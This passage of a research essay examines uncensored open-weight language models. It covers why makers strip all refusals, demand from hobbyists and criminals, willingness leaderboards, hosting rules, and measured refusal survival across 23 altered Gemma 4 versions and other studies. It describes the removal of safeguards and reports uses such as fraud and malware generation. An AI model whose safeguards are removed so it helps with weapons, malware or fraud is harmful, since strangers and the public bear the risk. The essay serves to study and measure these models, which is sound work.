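Hartford had used "uncensored" to describe a model's training data, whereas Venice advertised a low refusal rate. *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* (2025), a notice from OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models, gives the Venice edition a refusal rate of 2.2%, against 71% and 64% for two mainstream models. The 2.2% is Venice's own figure, and the notice gives no details about the test.

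Mainstream chatbots answer nearly all ordinary questions, so a test where they refuse about two-thirds of the questions must consist largely of requests that tend to trigger refusals. A 2.2% refusal rate on such a test is very low. But a customer can't tell whether those requests were mostly about sex and politics or mostly about weapons.

A single percentage is good advertising because customers can compare it at a glance, and a selective model would do badly in that comparison. Suppose a fifth of the test questions concerned weapons and malware. A model that refused only those questions would have a refusal rate of 20%, about nine times Venice's. Its seller could explain that most customers would never want the missing answers, but that explanation would take longer to read than a competitor's percentage. Dolphin advertises a smaller model in the same way, as having "lower refusal rates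 than other models in its class".

Venice also offers a model for role-play and adventure stories. Its customers need a model that writes fiction freely, but few are likely to need one that explains explosives, so selective removal would have suited it. According to Dolphin's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, however, the developers made it by further training the general Venice edition. Reusing a model that already refused very little was the easy way to build it. The role-play model therefore started without whatever refusals of dangerous requests the general edition had lost, although its customers had little to gain from that.

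### What people build and what they ask for

10a Labs' collection of 1,643 GitHub applications is still the best evidence about uses. The table lists the main types, with a guess in the last column at which refusals would get in the way of each.

| Type of application | Share | Refusals likely to get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 37% | Depends on the user |
| Cybersecurity tools | 16% | Hacking and malware |
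| Document processing | 16% | Any subject that turns up in the documents |
| Sexual role-play and storytelling | 6% | Erotica |
| Other | 25% | Varied |

These developers want different things. A release that dropped only the refusals of erotica would suit the fourth group but be nearly useless to the second, which is almost three times as large. Developers who process documents have reason to use an uncensored model because a program that summarises thousands of court files can't stop whenever one describes an assault.

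10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as malicious. These include tools for hacking and fraud, and applications for content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. That second group might include applications for extreme but lawful pornography, so the share built for serious harm could be lower than 25%. Only nine of the applications were dedicated malware generators. But a general chatbot classed as ambiguous will help with fraud if it has no refusals and its user asks.

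Dolphin models power 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a person's own computer. Ollama's registry includes Dolphin, so a developer can install it with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in only 14%. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. This growth sped up months before Heretic greatly increased the number of uncensored models, so ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available. 10a Labs believes developers deliberately left safeguards out of these applications, but its findings about Ollama make this less certain, since some developers may have picked Dolphin only because it was easy to install.

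*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied well-discussed threads from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Many of the members' reasons for using open models were unrelated to refusals, including privacy, low running costs and wanting a model that wouldn't change without notice. But members also complained about "paternalistic" safety filters, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, which some defended as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

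These are contested uses, and a selective model could serve them. The study is less useful for judging how common these uses are, because the researchers looked for themes and didn't count how many members held each view. People who want help with fraud may also be less willing to discuss it on a public forum than people who want horror stories.

Lin and colleagues looked where the second group would be more visible. They found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. The main uses of the models were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and instructions for building cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The team also found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, one of which reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

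That study shows that criminals want hazard refusals removed, but it is a poor guide to their share of the total demand. It counts sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, alongside hacking and malware. Some of the role-play involved children, which nobody should treat as a matter of taste, but the category also includes stories about adults. The download figures don't help much either. The most popular model on the researchers' list, with over 19 million downloads, was the base model Mistral 7B, from which nobody had removed any refusals.

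Political requests also create demand for uncensored models. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a paper from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models by requesting flyers and poems that criticised governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. A dissident who wants a poem mocking a dictator has a good reason to look for another model, but no obvious interest in erotica or malware.

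This evidence doesn't include what people type. Most uncensored models run on private computers, and Venice says it doesn't log prompts. An application on GitHub could have thousands of users or only its author. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, or about seven each. The sources show that uses vary widely, but not how many users would be satisfied with a model that still refused hazardous requests.

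### One release or 120

A simple illustration shows why varied tastes favour total removal. Suppose that there are ten kinds of refusal and that each user objects to three of them, chosen at random. A release satisfies a user if it drops all three. The number of possible sets of three is:

(10 × 9 × 8) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 120

A release that drops only five kinds of refusal satisfies only users whose three objections all fall within those five. This is true of 10 of the 120 possible sets of three objections, so the release satisfies about 8% of users. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

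| Kinds of refusal dropped | Sets of objections satisfied | Share of users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 8% |
| 7 | 35 | 29% |
| 8 | 56 | 47% |
| 9 | 84 | 70% |
| 10 | 120 | 100% |

Removing half of the refusals satisfies very few users, because one remaining refusal is enough to disappoint a user. Removing the tenth kind satisfies 36 more sets of requests, which is more than removing the first seven combined. A maker who has removed nine kinds therefore has a strong reason to remove the last one, even if it covers weapons.

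The maker could instead publish a separate version for each taste, but this would take 120 versions. Somebody would have to make, test and describe each one, and users would have to find the right one. There is little money for this. OpenRouter's *Venice* lists the Venice edition at $0.20 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $0.90 per million of output. SillyTavern, a program for role-play chats and one of the largest users there, had sent the model 409 million tokens, which would cost between about $80 and $370 at those prices. Venice has other income, including subscriptions, but a hobbyist who gives models away usually has no such income.

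The illustration exaggerates because real objections aren't random. If every user objected to the same three kinds of refusal, a release that dropped those three would satisfy everyone. More realistically, 90% of users might object only to refusals within five contested kinds, while the other 10% object to kinds chosen at random from all ten. A release that dropped only those five would then satisfy about 91% of users, and removing all refusals would add just 9 percentage points. A maker with even mild misgivings about removing weapons refusals might accept losing those users.

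Nobody knows which account is more accurate. The many cybersecurity tools on GitHub suggest that objections to hazard refusals are fairly common among developers. The forum threads suggest that many ordinary users would be content with fewer changes.

### Whether users mind losing other refusals

The calculation also assumes that users don't mind losing refusals they would never trigger. A novelist who never asks about nerve agents, for example, isn't directly affected if the model stops refusing those requests.

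But some users might avoid a model that helps with weapons, either on principle or because other people will use their copy. If these users are a share p of all users, total removal satisfies only 1 − p. If objections are random, a release that keeps only the weapons refusals satisfies 70% of users, so it does better than total removal once p exceeds 30%. If only 5% of users object to the weapons refusals, that release satisfies 95% and does better once p exceeds 5%. The case for total removal is therefore much weaker if few people want help with weapons.

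On r/LocalLLaMA, p is probably small. The members whom Lee and colleagues studied supported unrestricted fine-tuning and saw little risk of misuse. They thought there would be bad actors whether or not open models were available, and some expected restrictions to push people towards a black market with less trustworthy files. Someone who believes this has no reason to prefer a model that keeps its weapons refusals. The members did want to set their own safety standards, though, which is different from wanting no standards.

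Businesses are more likely to mind, because a company that puts a chatbot on its website has to answer for what it tells strangers, even in reply to requests the company never thought of. Abliteration.ai has built a product around this concern. Its *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* describes an unrestricted model with rules that each customer can set, and promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't". The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the company's models still won't write text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, although the company promotes them for work such as offensive hacking.

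A layer of rules also costs less than making 120 versions of a model. Ten switches, one for each kind of refusal, allow 1,024 combinations, which include all 120 preferences in the illustration. The seller needs only one model, and the most convenient is one without refusals, since a switch can't turn off a refusal that is still in the weights. This is Hartford's idea of adding values separately, sold as a service. It works for a company that controls access to the model, but anyone who can download the same weights can run them without the switches.

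So the assumption is reasonable for a hobbyist who uses a model alone but poor for anyone who offers it to others. Hobbyists download weights, while businesses often buy a service, which may be why the releases on Hugging Face follow hobbyists' preferences.

### Copies chosen by keyword

Most people who run a model at home need a compressed copy, so the volunteers who make these copies strongly influence which releases get used. They are mostly different people from the makers of the uncensored models. Only 24% of the makers that 10a Labs identified also published compressed copies. There are many makers, and 61% had published only one model, but three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies.

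Those three choose models in different ways. The largest, with 2,905 copies, takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. The second, with 936, picked models whose names or descriptions contained keywords associated with uncensoring. The third has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and only 6% of them are uncensored.

The keyword method favours total removal because it selects models by their label. If one maker publishes a model as "uncensored" and another publishes a version "for adult fiction, with weapons refusals kept", the first matches the search and gets a compressed copy without anyone requesting it. The second may not match, and then its maker has to compress it or hope someone requests a compressed copy. A maker could avoid this by calling the selective model "uncensored" too, but might then get complaints like the one Hartford received.

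This one account had a modest direct effect, since it made only 11% of the copies and Hugging Face no longer hosts its profile. But people also search by keyword. Olga writes in *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer* that the people who run a model directory noticed a rise in searches for "uncensored models" and added a ranking of them in response. There is no equally simple word for a model that has lost only its contested refusals.

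Some originals are copied far more than others. The average is 2.4 copies per original, but the Venice edition had 73. One prolific maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that maker the average falls to about 1.9. A well-known general release can therefore reach far more people than an obscure specialised one, even if the specialised one would suit many of them better. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

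A maker who releases a model with all refusals removed can't undo that by later publishing a version that removes only some, because copies of the first model remain even if the original is deleted. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to preserve image models, in which archivists re-uploaded models that another site had deleted and built a search page to help people find them.

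### Leaderboards that reward willingness

The ranking the directory added is the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard. It gives each model one score for its knowledge of sensitive or controversial subjects and another, out of ten, for how readily it engages with them. The questions are secret, so makers can't train a model on the answers.

In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, a user worked out that the willingness score came from only 11 questions, because every value was a multiple of 10/11. A model that failed one question would get 9.1 instead of 10. The user pointed out that a gap this small could be a fluke. It could also be deliberate, since a model whose maker chose to keep a refusal about weapons would lose the same 0.9 points as one that refused to tell a dirty joke.

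Because the questions are secret, a maker can't know how many concern hazards. If none do, a selective model could get full marks, but the safe way to get a high score is still to remove all refusals. The same user proposed making the test harsher by adding a nastier question whenever the least restricted model answered the nastiest existing one. Under that rule, even a model that had lost all its contested refusals would eventually score lower than one that answered anything.

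The leaderboard's pseudonymous creator, DontPlanToEnd, planned to add more questions and to test models both with and without an instruction to act uncensored. They thought people would rather find a model that does what they want however they use it. That fairly describes what users want when they look for a model, and a model can provide it without helping anyone else with a weapon.

Another member of the community has given willingness still more weight. The formula that darkc0de, in *UGI Index*, uses to rank models is:

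index = (3 × knowledge + 2 × intelligence + writing) × willingness

Here "knowledge" is the leaderboard's score for uncensored information. Because willingness multiplies everything else, good writing can't easily make up for refusals. A selective model with a willingness of 8 would have to score 25% higher on the part in brackets to equal a model with a willingness of 10. darkc0de calls the formula a personal rule of thumb and wants the top models to be "OBEDIENT to the user".

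It is hard to tell how much these rankings influence makers. Many release models that never appear on a leaderboard, and removing all refusals was common in 2023. But a hobbyist who earns nothing from a model may care about recognition, and models get no credit in these rankings for refusals their makers deliberately kept.

### What the platforms' rules reward

Hosting platforms could encourage selective removal by treating it more leniently. Hugging Face's rules do this only narrowly and indirectly. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, people must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Keeping a model's refusals on those two subjects would be an obvious way to comply. Someone who removed every refusal and took no other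 precaution would seem to break this rule.

Outside those subjects, the policy gives a maker little guidance. Its list of restricted content includes harassment, hate speech and sexual content made without consent, but these mostly describe material rather than models. Hugging Face can also judge risks case by case and restrict a model that doesn't clearly break any listed rule, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets out no criteria. A maker who spent days preserving the weapons refusals couldn't be confident that this would count in the model's favour.

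Enforcement gives developers even less reason to keep some refusals. Lin and colleagues say that Hugging Face acts only when users report a model. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left up many others without safeguards. For a developer who wants to avoid removal, describing a model as general-purpose is much easier than keeping some of its refusals.

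GitHub's policy also depends heavily on purpose. It bans projects that are designed for or encourage using AI to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub judges each project in context, including how its developers configure and market it. An application that blocked those three uses would probably fare better than one that advertised them. But a general chatbot that lacks refusals doesn't clearly break the rule, so its developer has no need to add any.

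American law adds no further pressure. 商傳媒 reported in September 2026 that no federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary framework for pre-release safety checks didn't cover open models.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* criticised an "all-or-nothing" view of open releases and favoured more ways to control how people share and reuse models, including tags that describe a project. The newsletter discussed releases in general, not refusals, but a tag that recorded which refusals a model keeps would fit its approach. Such a tag would also give people who search by keyword an alternative to "uncensored".

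## Twenty-three versions of Gemma 4: finding out which refusals survived

A tag that lists the refusals a model keeps is only useful if somebody has tested them. Makers of uncensored models seldom test refusals by subject, but in 2026 a hobbyist called DreamFast published *Gemma 4 E4B*, which compared 23 altered versions of a small open-weight model from Google. DreamFast chose versions that were popular or recent on Hugging Face, and gave each of them and the original the same 400 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing models. A language model then judged all 9,600 answers.

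The original complied with 123 of the 400 requests (30.8%), mostly because it complied with all 100 that asked for copyrighted text. It complied with only 23 of the other 300 (7.7%). The copyright requests can't show whether an edit removed any refusals, because the original didn't refuse any of them.

Most of the deliberate removals were thorough. Of the 23 versions, 12 complied with more than 90% of the 400 requests, and one complied with all of them. Three of the versions that refused most often came from makers with other aims, such as improving the model's reasoning or making it less evasive.

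### Uneven survival

The totals hide large differences between subjects. The table shows how often the original and three of the altered versions complied.

| Subject | Requests | Original | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 2% | 52% | 91% | 27% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 12% | 97% | 99% | 78% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0% | 40% | 52% | 64% |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 8% | 42% | 78% | 48% |
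| Misinformation | 65 | 14% | 97% | 100% | 91% |
| Other harmful content | 22 | 0% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Copyright | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| All subjects | 400 | 31% | 76% | 91% | 72% |
| All except copyright | 300 | 8% | 68% | 88% | 64% |

Version A lost nearly all its refusals of cybercrime requests but kept about half of those for chemical and biological requests. Version B lost most of the chemical and biological refusals but kept about half of those for harassment. Few people who wanted a selective model would choose either combination. The uncensored models that Lin and colleagues tested kept a similarly unhelpful mix of refusals.

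Version C is the most popular of the 23, with about 796,000 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next. It complied with only 72% of the requests, so people who downloaded it got a less thorough removal of refusals than "uncensored" implies.

Some of version C's failures to comply were probably signs of damage rather than refusals, which a compliance rate doesn't distinguish. It gave 24 blank answers, and another 39 hit the length limit before finishing. It also scored 66% on a mathematics test, compared with 87% for the original. DreamFast thinks models this damaged can't write coherent chemistry, which might explain the low figure for that subject.

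Another version's maker had labelled it uncensored, but it complied with 123 requests, the same number as the original. The edit seems to have done almost nothing. The equal totals are partly a coincidence, because the edited version complied with two more requests about cybercrime, one fewer about illegal activity and one fewer about copyright.

### Why the surviving refusals are accidental

Compliance with requests about chemical and biological hazards ranged from 2% to 100% across the 23 versions. Refusals in this category should have survived fairly consistently if makers had wanted to keep them, and DreamFast doesn't describe any of the versions as an attempt to do so.

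The refusals that survived may have been the hardest to remove. The original model already complied with some requests about cybercrime and misinformation, which suggests that its refusals on those subjects were relatively weak, and versions A and B lost almost all of them. The original complied with only one of the 56 chemical and biological requests and none of the harassment requests, and more of those refusals survived. Since abliteration weakens many kinds of refusal together, an edit that was slightly too weak could produce this pattern unintentionally. This doesn't explain why version B lost most of its chemical and biological refusals too.

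A refusal that survives by accident gives little protection. If version A refuses to help someone with a poison, they can go to the same website, download the version that complied with all 400 requests, and run it on the same computer. They can also ask version A a different question, because it answered about half of them.

Refusals that survive by accident are also likely to disappear in later releases, since the people who make and compare these models usually treat them as defects. One version in the comparison kept nearly all of the model's other abilities but complied with only 57% of the chemical and biological requests. DreamFast had the results for each subject and could have described this lower compliance as an advantage for ordinary users, but the page describes it as a drawback of the edit. A maker who reads this will probably try to remove the remaining refusals.

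### Sokhansanj's 50 prompts

The Gemma comparison covers only one original model. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, in the version published in October 2025, covers several model families. Removal was extensive there too, but incomplete. The 20 altered models, each given 50 unsafe prompts, had a compliance rate of 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models.

Compliance rose in every category of harm. For harmful instructions, such as a script for defrauding elderly people, it went from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for prompts about bias and stereotyping. Sokhansanj suggests that makers may not have prioritized those refusals when putting together their training data.

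That is a little surprising, because complaints about political caution were among the original reasons for making uncensored models. But many of the bias prompts asked for help with discrimination, such as rules for denying loans to immigrants, and someone who dislikes political lectures may not want that help. The result could also come from the original models' training rather than from how they were altered. Either way, the result is weak evidence of selective removal, because the altered models became more willing to answer these prompts too.

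The exact percentages depend partly on which language model judged the answers. A September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a different judge and gave compliance rates of 74.1% and 18.8%. The change of judge probably accounts for some of the difference from the published figures, though the two versions may differ in other ways. Anyone who relies on the precise figures should also read the two-page annotation the journal published in January 2026. The gap between altered and unaltered models is so large that a change of a few points hardly affects the main finding.

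### How many refusals are enough

Suppose a maker tries to keep a model's weapons refusals and then tests the result with ten requests about weapons. Even if the model refuses all ten, it might still comply with many other weapons requests.

If a model complies with a share p of such requests, and the test requests are a random sample of them, the probability that it refuses n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest share that is still reasonably consistent with n refusals is the one that makes this probability 5%:

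p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With ten refusals, p is about 26%. A model that complies with a quarter of all weapons requests would still refuse ten in a row about one time in 20. The table gives p for longer runs of refusals.

| Refusals in a row, with no exceptions | Compliance rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 22 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten requests per subject is a realistic number. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test around ten requests in each of 14 categories and added 60 more from real conversations. They mainly wanted to study how models word their refusals. Ten examples per category can be enough for that, but they are too few to show that a model reliably refuses.

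The second row of the table covers the original Gemma model, which refused all 22 requests for other harmful content. That result is still consistent with the model complying with up to 13% of similar requests.

To lower the limit to 1%, a maker needs 299 refusals in a row for each subject, or 2,990 for ten subjects. If the model complies once, it must refuse 472 other requests for that subject to support the same limit.

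A hobbyist may not need a limit as strict as 1%. Showing that the model complies with at most 5% of requests takes 59 refusals per subject, or 590 answers for ten subjects. Ten random requests on a subject can show that an edit has gone badly wrong, but not that it has worked. If an edit has removed half of the weapons refusals, the chance that the model refuses all ten weapons requests is less than one in a thousand.

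Estimates from small categories are also imprecise when the results are mixed. Version B complied with 13 of the 25 harassment requests, or 52%, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 33.5% to 70%. It complied with 51 of the 56 chemical and biological requests, or 91%, with an interval from 81% to 96%. The intervals don't overlap, so Version B very probably refuses harassment requests more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

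Even identical models can get different results. Two of the 23 versions had the same weights, and DreamFast set both to choose the most likely next word each time, which should remove most of the randomness. One complied with 397 of the 400 requests and the other with 394. The difference may come from the computer's rounding or from the judge. It is small across 400 requests, but if all three were in the same 25-request category, that category's result would change by 12 percentage points.

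The calculation also assumes that the test requests represent everything people might ask about a subject. Test sets rarely do, since somebody wrote them and many of the requests may be similar. Makers may also have used the requests in a public set to alter their models, in which case testing with that set would exaggerate how many refusals had disappeared in general. Sokhansanj avoided the well-known sets for this reason.

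### Answers that are hard to count

Counting refusals also requires deciding which answers are refusals. The easiest method is to search for typical phrases, as Hartford's filter and Heretic do, but models have changed how they refuse. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A list that relies on "I'm sorry" would now miss most of those refusals unless they contained another listed phrase.

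Phrase matching can also misclassify hedged answers. A model may warn that picking locks is often illegal and then explain how to do it. A phrase search can count the warning as a refusal even though the user got the instructions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts such answers as compliance and uses a language model to recognise them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which collected about 14.3 million judgements of model answers, also rejects fixed rules because they can't handle partial help and soft refusals.

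The errors can be very large. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tried a phrase detector on answers from five mainstream models. It labelled fewer than 1% of the answers unsafe, while a language model judge labelled an average of 8% to 13% unsafe, depending on how the requests were worded. The judge's labels were much closer to those of a human who checked a sample of the answers.

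People still have to tell the judge what counts as compliance. Suppose a model responds to a request about making a drug with a few vague sentences that wouldn't help anyone. Sokhansanj's preprint classes this as partial compliance and counts it in its compliance rates. The instructions for one of the judges in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) class an answer that stays too vague as non-compliance. The same model could therefore get quite different scores from two careful studies, and a maker who compared the percentages might think one version had kept more refusals than another.

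### How far to trust a judge

Judges given the same instructions can also disagree. Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared the labels with those of five language models. The models sorted each answer into one of six categories, such as a refusal with an explanation or full compliance. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 57.3% to 99.3%. On just whether an answer complied or not, agreement ranged from 68.3% to 99.7%.

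The best judge did very well, but only one person labelled the answers, and someone else might have sorted some of them differently. The worst judge would be useless for checking a selective release because it got the basic question wrong for almost a third of the answers, so it could easily count lost refusals as kept, or the reverse.

Judges seem most reliable when a request is obviously dangerous. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to classify requests as safe, unsafe or usable for both good and bad purposes. Every judge rated fewer than 10% of requests as safe in a group about violence and other overt harms. In a group about matters such as financial advice and automated decisions, the share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81%, depending on the judge.

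This matters for the borderline requests that make selective removal difficult. Vishnubhotla's group didn't test erotica or dark fiction, but a horror story that includes a working poison seems at least as hard to classify as financial advice. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for testing judges, includes an answer that one specialised judge classified as safe and another as unsafe.

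A judge can also refuse to evaluate an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that when the makers of a Brazilian model used Claude to score its answers, Claude declined to score two of the six safety items. The software averaged the other four without a warning. The judge that Li and colleagues used declined to classify only 0.5% of answers, which would rarely matter in a large test. But the refusals are likely to fall on the most disturbing answers, which a maker most needs to check.

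### Asking in different words

A model can refuse every request in a test and still comply when one of them is reworded. Zhou and colleagues took 370 harmful requests and made four other versions of each, including a paraphrase, a Chinese translation and an indirect question. They gave all five versions to five mainstream models. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other version.

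To check whether the new failures were due to chance, the researchers gave two of the models the original requests five times each. The wording of the answers often changed, but no safe answer became unsafe, so the new failures came from rewording the requests. No single kind of rewording was the most dangerous for every model, so testers can't pick the worst one and use it for every request.

On average, a single wording revealed only about 53% of the requests that a model would answer unsafely in at least one of the five wordings, and three wordings revealed about 85%. Testing each request in three wordings would triple the maker's work, from 3,000 answers to 9,000.

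The models in this experiment still had their original safeguards. Rewording might have a greater effect on an uncensored model whose remaining refusals are already weak, but the experiment didn't test that. The models also refused at least one reworded version of between 6% and 18% of the harmless requests they had answered in the original wording. A maker who wanted a model to write love scenes reliably would need to test those requests in several wordings too.

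### What existing tests cover

A maker can use an existing test. Like HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AIR-Bench and AILuminate divide unsafe requests into categories. Researchers can run them on any model that produces text and compare refusal rates by subject. *Safety Mid-Training* uses AIR-Bench, HarmBench and several other benchmarks, and scores the answers with language model judges.

These tests suit only half of the task, which is checking the refusals a selective model should keep. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that SORRY-Bench, AIR-Bench and AILuminate treat refusal as the only desired response. A selective model that answered a request for a dirty joke would lose marks if the test included such requests. The maker could avoid this by ignoring the total score and checking only the categories the model is supposed to refuse.

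XSTest, by contrast, includes 250 harmless prompts that a model ought to answer. It can reveal over-refusals, such as the warning about killing a process. But a love scene or a violent story is less clearly harmless, and a model could do well on XSTest while refusing to write either. To check that contested refusals like these were gone, a maker would probably have to write extra requests. That takes some time but no special knowledge, and the maker presumably already knows which refusals were annoying.

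Requests about serious hazards are harder to write. The tester needs to know enough chemistry or biology to cover the dangerous parts of the subject, not just reword questions about the same famous poisons. Ordinary models are little help. One refused to write variations of several violent requests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues were using, so they wrote the variations by hand. A maker of uncensored models could use an uncensored model instead, but would still need an expert to tell whether the questions covered the subject.

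Experts are also useful for judging the answers. Someone without the right knowledge might count a confident but useless recipe as compliance, which is reasonable if the only question is whether the model refused, but exaggerates the danger. A worse mistake is to label an answer a refusal because it declines in general terms, when it also mentions the one detail a knowledgeable attacker was missing. Few hobbyists know a chemist who could check for this, and even fewer would want to collect 299 answers about chemical weapons on their own computer.

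### The cost of a check

The computing takes little time by comparison. DreamFast generated all 9,600 answers in 12 hours on one high-end consumer graphics card, and judging them took about six more hours. Each version therefore took 30 minutes to generate and about 15 to judge. At the same speed, 3,000 answers from a model of this size would take just under four hours to generate and less than two to judge, though larger models would take longer.

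DreamFast lost about 36 of 77 hours of graphics card time to repeated runs and other problems, including some in tests of the models' abilities. In one run, connection failures left 108 of the 400 requests to the original model with blank responses, but the software reported those requests as successful. A tester who didn't notice might have counted the blank responses as refusals.

Hiring a commercial model as the judge wouldn't cost much either. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) lists GPT-4o at $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Suppose the judge has to read 2,000 tokens for each answer, including its instructions, and writes 50 in reply. Judging 3,000 answers would then cost:

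(6 million × $2.50 + 0.15 million × $10) / 1 million = $16.50

Testing three wordings of every request would bring the cost to about $50. That is a noticeable expense for somebody who gives models away, but hardly a prohibitive one. A maker could also do a rough check of 590 answers for a little over $3.

Free judges may be good enough for many purposes. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b agreed with Sokhansanj on 94.3% of decisions about whether a model had complied, and Sokhansanj expects open models to replace the more expensive judge. Much smaller open models can handle some of the judging. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared three, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, against the judges its researchers normally used. The small judges agreed with the usual ones on 85% to 91% of decisions about whether a model had complied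 with a harmful request, and on 94% to 95% of decisions about whether it had refused a harmless one.

In that experiment, the overall compliance rate on harmful requests stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% with all four judges, because many of their disagreements cancelled out. They might not cancel out in a category with only 25 answers, so a maker would have to read the doubtful answers. The judges could also all have made the same mistakes, which comparing them with one another would not reveal.

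Software can also sort the requests by subject. Li and colleagues used an existing safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to put their candidate requests into 14 categories before choosing which to include. A maker could do the same with the requests that a model still refuses and learn within minutes whether most of them concern weapons or sex. When Hartford filtered WizardLM's data in 2023, learning this would have taken many hours of reading.

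With cheap judges, a maker can therefore find out in an evening whether an edit has removed most of the weapons refusals. A reliable guarantee about weapons still requires well-chosen questions, several wordings and an expert. Cost is a reasonable explanation for why early makers didn't record which refusals survived, but it is much less convincing for releases in 2026.

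## Releases and experiments that remove only some refusals

A few companies have published models that drop some refusals and keep others, and researchers have developed methods that could do the same with much less work. These exceptions suggest what a hobbyist would need to make a selective release.

### Hermes 4 and its three exceptions

Nous Research, the developer of the Minos classifier, also makes a series of open-weight models called Hermes. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RefusalBench, a test for refusals that the company ran on the latest of these. The company wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse. Another company's language model then judged whether each answer was a refusal.

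A model earns credit for answering in 29 of the categories and for refusing in the other three, which are harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. Nous therefore decided subject by subject which refusals a good model should keep. Very few makers of uncensored models seem to do this.

Weapons and malware are not among the three exceptions. Leading models usually refuse such requests, so both are presumably among the 29 other categories, where a model would gain credit for helping. The exceptions Nous chose therefore don't separate hazard refusals from contested ones.

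The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 out of 100 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it didn't. One smaller version scored 59.5 with reasoning and 49.0 without, and another scored 74.3 with reasoning and 39.9 without. Twelve models from other developers scored between about 5 and 51. These totals don't show whether Hermes 4 refused the requests in the three exceptional categories, but Nous also published the answers from its tests, so readers can count the refusals themselves.

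A rough calculation shows how little the exceptions affect the total. If the prompts are spread evenly over the categories, the three exceptions make up 3/32 of the score, or about 9.4%:

score = 90.6 × (share of other requests answered) + 9.4 × (share of exceptional requests refused)

A model that answers everything would score 90.6, and one that refuses everything would score 9.4. A score of 57.1 could come from a model that keeps every exceptional refusal and answers 53% of the other requests, or from one that keeps none of those refusals and answers 63%. A developer who chose between versions by this total alone might pick one that had lost all three kinds of refusal, if it answered enough of the other requests.

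RefusalBench still improves on a plain refusal count like Heretic's, because it includes some requests that a model should refuse. A maker who wanted to protect weapons refusals could add weapons requests to that group and give the group more weight.

Nous trained Hermes 4 on about 5 million examples, and the largest model took 71,616 hours of processor time, or more than two weeks on 192 processors. Nearly all of this training went into making a general assistant that can do mathematics, write code and hold a conversation. The refusal policy required only a list of categories and a few hours of writing, perhaps a few days.

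### Two versions of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often declined to answer questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, or answered with the government's view. In 2025, two American companies retrained the model to answer such questions. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, called its version R1 1776, and Microsoft called its version MAI-DS-R1.

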